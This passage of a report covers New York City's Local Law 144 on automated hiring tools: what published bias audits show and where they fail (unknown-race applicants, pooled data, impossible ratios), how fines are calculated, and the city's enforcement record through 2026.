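|---|---|---|
| NBC Universal | 4.1 million, from several employers | At least 0.82 |
| Morgan Stanley | 263,064 | 0.903 |
| Bloomberg | 7,930 | At least 0.83 |
| The Hartford | 140 and 136, for two jobs | 0.33 |
| Frito-Lay | Not given | 0.62 |

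Small samples can produce low ratios by chance even when a tool is fair, and The Hartford's audit includes a warning that its ratios "may be volatile or meaningless". Alternatively, the large audits may look good because they combine many jobs. Five audits are too few to show which explanation is right.

### What 116 audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the University of Pennsylvania and Stanford, has the fullest collection of audit reports. The researchers began searching when enforcement started in July 2023 and spent hundreds of hours looking. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 employers and vendors. A report can cover several tools or jobs, so they counted each combination of tool and job as a separate audit, for a total of 116. The ACLU's New York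 affiliate had criticised the rules, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the results.

The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They contrast this with an industry report's finding that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The comparison is weak evidence of how many companies comply, because much of that software may not meet the definition of an AEDT.

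Of the audit reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data was worthless as evidence. In one case, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results didn't measure how the tool treats anyone. In another, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

Some results based on historical data were identical across reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue. The researchers call these "silent duplicates". Pooling data from several employers would explain them and is legal, but it was unclear from the reports whether this was the reason. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

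Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from the results by race or by race and sex combined, and none from the results by sex alone. The researchers also looked separately at each set of results, such as all the ratios by race for one tool, and found a low ratio in 23% of the sets. In 41% of those sets, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

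The 53% figure is closer than it seems to Wright and colleagues' finding that almost no ratios were low. They counted individual ratios, while the 53% counts audits with at least one ratio below 0.8. A full audit has 23 ratios: two by sex, seven by race and 14 for the combined groups. If each had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would contain a low one. The 53% does show that many employers and vendors publish unflattering figures, which is evidence against the idea that they usually withhold bad audits.

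The team left a plagiarism detector and an image analyser from HackerRank out of this analysis. Being selected by either tool is bad for the applicant, so a low ratio would not be a bad sign.

In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1. That should be impossible, since the rules require dividing each group's rate by the highest rate. DCI Consulting Group did most of these audits, on HireVue tools at the four companies with duplicate results. It had aggregated the data in a way that sometimes led it to divide by the rate of a group other than the highest. Another auditor had apparently divided by the highest rate among groups with more than 2% of the applicants.

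Comparing groups with the best large group stops a handful of people from setting the benchmark for everyone else, but it also raises the other ratios. Suppose a small group has a selection rate of 60%, the best large group has 50% and a third group has 45%. The third group's ratio is 0.75 under the rules, which compare it with the small group, and 0.90 if the auditor compares it with the large group.

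These cases are concentrated in a few companies, which is a reason to be careful with all the percentages calculated by audit. An employer that publishes results for many jobs is counted many times, and some of its results may duplicate another employer's.

The rules require employers to give the date they began using the tool, but the researchers couldn't find it for 86% of audits. They couldn't identify the job for 62%, though the rules don't require employers to name it. Some reports still drew sweeping conclusions. A dashboard for one vendor's tool marked every result green based only on test data. BABL AI stated whether tools had "passed" its criteria, even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published BABL AI audit with a failure. BABL AI may have been lenient, but its clients would also have little reason to publish a failed audit.

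An employer needs a new audit every year to keep using a tool, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 employers and vendors may have broken the rule, while others may have stopped using or selling the tool, posted a new report after the search ended, or put it where the researchers didn't look. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Employers often replaced the old report at the same web address, so the earlier figures would have been lost if the researchers had not saved copies.

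### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the calculations left out some applicants because their race or sex was unknown. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered those whose race and sex were known.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could change the results. Suppose a group has A known applicants, the tool selected S of them, and x applicants are of unknown group. The group's true selection rate is lowest if all x people belong to it and the tool rejected every one, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected every one:

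S ÷ (A + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (S + x) ÷ (A + x)

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the highest group gives a range for the impact ratio.

In the résumé-screening example in DCWP's rules, the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. It selected 95 of 226 Black men, and their ratio is 0.806. If all 250 were Black men whom the tool rejected, their selection rate would be 95 ÷ 476, or 20.0%. White men's rate is 52.2%, so the ratio would be 0.38. If the tool had selected all 250, the rate would be 345 ÷ 476, or 72.5%, and the ratio 1.39. (The calculation keeps white men as the comparison group. Under the rules, Black men would now have the highest rate and a ratio of 1.00, and white men's would be 0.72.)

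Across the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people were divided among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. In the rules' example, Black men are about 9% of the people whose group is known, so under this assumption about 22 of the 250 missing people would be Black men, and their impact ratio could lie between about 0.73 and 0.90.

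Even the 28% is pessimistic, because the lower limit still assumes that the tool rejected every missing member of the group. But the ranges are also too narrow in one way, because they hold the other groups' rates fixed. If some of the missing people were white men whom the tool selected, white men's rate would rise and everyone else's ratio would fall. Group size also matters. In the rules' example, the ratio for the 17 Native American women could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.84. The 70% therefore shows how little the audits can rule out and is not an estimate of how many tools are biased.

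Auditors could easily narrow these ranges by finding out whether the tool selected the people whose race or sex is unknown. If it had selected 120 of the 250, the ratio for Black men would lie between 0.51 and 1.19, whatever the 250 people's race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to report results for this group and to calculate such ranges.

### What pooled data can hide

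Researchers need results for individual jobs to find out whether pooling conceals disparities, but published audits often lack them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such results from Pymetrics, a company whose software recommends applicants based on how they play online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could not edit or block the research.

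In the pooled data, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, and no racial group's ratio falls below 0.8. Researchers from Pymetrics had earlier published pooled results with the same outcome.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as having an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests. By this measure, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions had an adverse impact, and these received about 15% of their applications.

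For this vendor, pooling data across jobs hid disparities in individual jobs. The city's rules allow the same kind of pooling, and Bommasani and colleagues interpret DCWP's résumé-screening example as combining data from different positions and even different employers. They recommend that auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position.

The study doesn't show how often this happens in New York. The data end before enforcement began and come from applicants around the world, with London the most common city. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race. Game-based tests may work differently from résumé screeners. The researchers couldn't see whom the employers hired or check whether the games predicted good work.

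Audits of single jobs would also bring back the small-sample problem. The Pymetrics positions averaged about 2,400 applications each, while The Hartford's two jobs had 140 and 136. An employer with so few applicants could publish a ratio for each job, but many of those ratios would mean very little. Larger employers could reasonably publish both the pooled ratio and the ratio for every job with enough applicants.

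## How the city has enforced the rules

Employers don't file their bias audits with the city, so DCWP learns of a violation only if someone reports it or its own staff look for it. It has mostly relied on complaints. DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report an employer or employment agency that used a tool without having it audited, posting a summary of the audit or giving the required notices. They can complain online without an account. In August 2026 the page still said that enforcement "will begin" on July 5, 2023.

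If DCWP concludes that an employer broke the law, it can seek a fine before a city administrative tribunal. The city's lawyers can also ask a court to order the employer to comply. Local Law 144 does not limit candidates' existing rights to sue or the power of the city's Commission on Human Rights to act against discrimination.

The fines are for missing audits, summaries and notices, not for a low impact ratio.

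### How the fines add up

The statute sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and for each other violation on the same day, and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. An employer commits a separate violation each day it uses a tool without a valid audit or a posted summary, and each time it fails to notify a candidate or employee.

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule*, part of the Rules of the City of New York, sets the penalty at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second, and $1,500 for each later one. An employer that defaults in the case pays $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

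The total depends on what counts as a second violation. Under the schedule, a violation counts as a second one only if the employer has pleaded guilty, lost a case or settled over the same provision within the previous two years, "unless otherwise specified by law". An employer facing its first case could therefore argue that the penalty is $375 for every day. But the statute's minimum of $500 for "each subsequent violation" suggests that the penalty rises on the second day. The table shows the total under both readings.

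| Use of a tool without a valid audit | Every day costs $375 | The rate rises after each day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $11,250 | $43,725 |
| 365 days | $136,875 | $546,225 |

The 30-day figure on the right is $375 + $1,350 + (28 × $1,500). Over a year, the right-hand total is close to Wright and colleagues' maximum of $547,500, so an employer with no earlier violations might pay only a quarter of that maximum.

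Fines for missed notices can add up faster. Suppose an employer scores 200 applicants from the city on one day and has notified none of them. At $375 each, the fines come to $75,000. The law requires the employer to tell people that it will use a tool and, in a separate paragraph, which qualifications the tool will assess. The schedule treats each paragraph that DCWP charges as a separate violation, so the total could be $150,000. The employer could have avoided these fines by posting a timely general notice on its website.

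### Why applicants rarely complain

These sums matter only if DCWP brings a case, and complaints can give it a reason to do so. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, told the City Council that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints about the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

Applicants can complain only if they know that software scored them. The law relies mainly on a notice from the employer to tell them, so when an employer skips the notice, the people most likely to report the violation are unlikely to know about the tool. Employers don't have to notify applicants from outside the city. Applicants who do find out about the tool still can't see how much its score counted, and employers decide for themselves whether it counted enough for the law to apply. Applicants also have little to gain from complaining, since the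 law sets fines but no compensation for them.

Sam Levine, DCWP's commissioner since the start of 2026, has described the same problem for shoppers. In *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay in The Nation, he recalls the Jewish women who organised a boycott of kosher butchers on the Lower East Side in 1902. They could do it because everyone saw the same price rise. A shopper whose app shows her a personal price can't tell whether her neighbours are paying more too. Levine was writing about prices and wages, but rejected job applicants are in much the same position. Each knows only about her own rejection, so a difference between groups appears only when someone combines the results.

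### The State Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, gives the fullest account. DCI conducts bias audits under the law and produced most of the bias audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found impossible ratios above 1, so the Comptroller's staff may have reviewed some of DCI's work. The other account is from the law firm DLA Piper, which advises employers on complying. Both firms could gain business if employers expect stricter enforcement, but their accounts agree on the main findings.

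The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line. Operators misrouted 75% of the test calls about hiring tools, and those calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take her complaint to the employer she was complaining about. Most of the calls were not logged as complaints about AEDTs, and DCWP's complaint records often lacked the subject or outcome. Neither account of the test gives the number of calls, so the 75% may rest on a small sample. Even so, the result makes the low number of complaints hard to interpret, because some people may have tried to complain and failed.

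The Comptroller's staff also checked DCWP's review of 32 companies that researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had identified as having published bias audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

Nobody has ruled on those 17, and several could involve the same company, so they don't show that half the companies broke the law. But a few close calls can't explain a gap of 17 to one. The gap is also consistent with the errors and omissions that Gerchick and colleagues found in published reports. DCWP reviewed only companies that had published something, so its review provides no information about employers with no audit on their websites.

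DCWP staff did not use the department's own "Enforcement Workbook", which it had written with formal procedures for investigations, in the review. They also did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had advised DCWP on writing the rules. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller presumed that the same failures extended beyond the 32 companies.

DCWP rarely looked for violations on its own initiative, although the law allows it to. It did not track when companies' yearly audits were due or follow up leads from federal discrimination cases or complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Comptroller's staff searched both sources for vendors and employers that the law might cover. Timko and Schmidt report that enforcement actions were "rare" and that DCWP did not check whether employers had fixed the problems.

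Mayuga's testimony to the Council, given in the last week of the period the Comptroller examined, helps explain this. She said her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. She described its approach as "education-first". DCWP had held roundtables for employers, auditors and civil rights groups and published an FAQ, but the Comptroller considered its outreach minimal.

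The explanation is only partly convincing. DCWP carried out 1,230 investigations in 2025 and won a $38.9 million settlement from Starbucks under a law on workers' schedules, according to *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), from a March budget hearing. So the agency could handle large cases against employers. Bias audits call for different skills, but the agency doesn't need those skills to check whether a summary is online and less than a year old.

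### What DCWP agreed to change

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources were the reason it relied on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it agreed to:

- explain how to file a complaint about a hiring tool, train staff across its divisions and track each complaint to its conclusion
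- consult the Office of Technology and Innovation and review bias audits more thoroughly
- monitor whether employers renew their audits each year
- interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

Demonstrations and interviews could make a real difference, because DCWP can't learn from a website how recruiters use a score.

But DCWP declined to study why it receives so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found, though it may look into some. These refusals matter more than the count of 10 out of 13 suggests. A better complaint system helps people who know that a tool scored them, and most applicants don't. DCWP's claim to have seen no evidence of widespread violations is also a weak reason not to look for them.

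The changes could even favour employers that publish nothing. When an employer posts an audit, DCWP can check it and knows when to check again, but an employer that has never posted one may hear from DCWP only if someone complains. DLA Piper told its clients that they may expect "stringent enforcement". That warning seems reasonable for employers with a published audit, but whether it applies to the rest depends on whether DCWP does more than it agreed to do.

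### Enforcement since January 2026

DCWP's new leadership seems more inclined to go beyond it. Levine previously ran the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, where he pursued hidden fees and subscription traps, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). When Mayor-elect Zohran Mamdani announced Levine's appointment in December 2025, he said many existing laws were going unenforced for lack of money and spoke of doubling DCWP's funding, according to Streetsblog's *Mamdani appoints pro labor lawyer to run worker protection agency* (2025).

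The increase so far is much smaller. The mayor's preliminary budget for fiscal year 2027 gave DCWP about $74.7 million and 484 authorised posts. By Levine's testimony in May, the figures had risen to $78.5 million and 561 posts, the most the agency has ever had. It is due to receive 181 new posts by fiscal year 2029, costing $17.9 million, or about a quarter of the preliminary budget. But the number of people actually working there fell from 425 in March to 409 in May. Levine told the Council that the first year's new posts would go towards putting major new laws into effect, but Local Law 144 is not among those laws.

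DCWP also has a new Research and Analytics Division. WilmerHale, another law firm that advises companies, expects the division to help with complex investigations that rely on data (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026). The division could repeat the Cornell students' search of employers' websites on a larger scale. It would still need to find out which employers use a covered tool, and the commissioner's power to issue subpoenas could help. WilmerHale tells companies to list their automated employment decision tools now.

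In the autumn Levine set out his approach to AI in public. On September 30 he gave the keynote address at an event at the CUNY School of Law (announced in the New York City Policy Forum's *Governing AI for Workers and Consumers*, 2026). His strategy was to enforce existing laws and strengthen the city's ability to challenge technology companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). On October 5 he testified at a City Council hearing on AI, where the city's elected Public Advocate questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google (NYC Public Advocate press release, 2026).

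Web and news searches found no penalty, settlement or lawsuit under Local Law 144 as of early December 2026. A small fine might not have made the news, and enforcement actions before mid-2025 were described as "rare", which leaves open that there were some. The cases Levine listed for the Council in March and May concerned matters such as delivery workers' pay, work schedules and deceptive sales. The case closest to hiring did not involve software; DCWP accused three employment agencies of charging job seekers illegal advance fees.

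The rules do not appear to have changed. In late July 2026, DCWP's entry on the city's rules site still listed the version that took effect on July 5, 2023, with no amendment. The New York City Council passed Local Law 25 of 2026, which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees, including in hiring, but the study places no new duties on private employers.

DCWP's latest proposal on AI, announced on October 20, would require companies that use customer-service chatbots to tell customers when they are dealing with an automated system and let them speak to a person instead, according to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. Job applicants scored by software can ask for a person but have no right to one.
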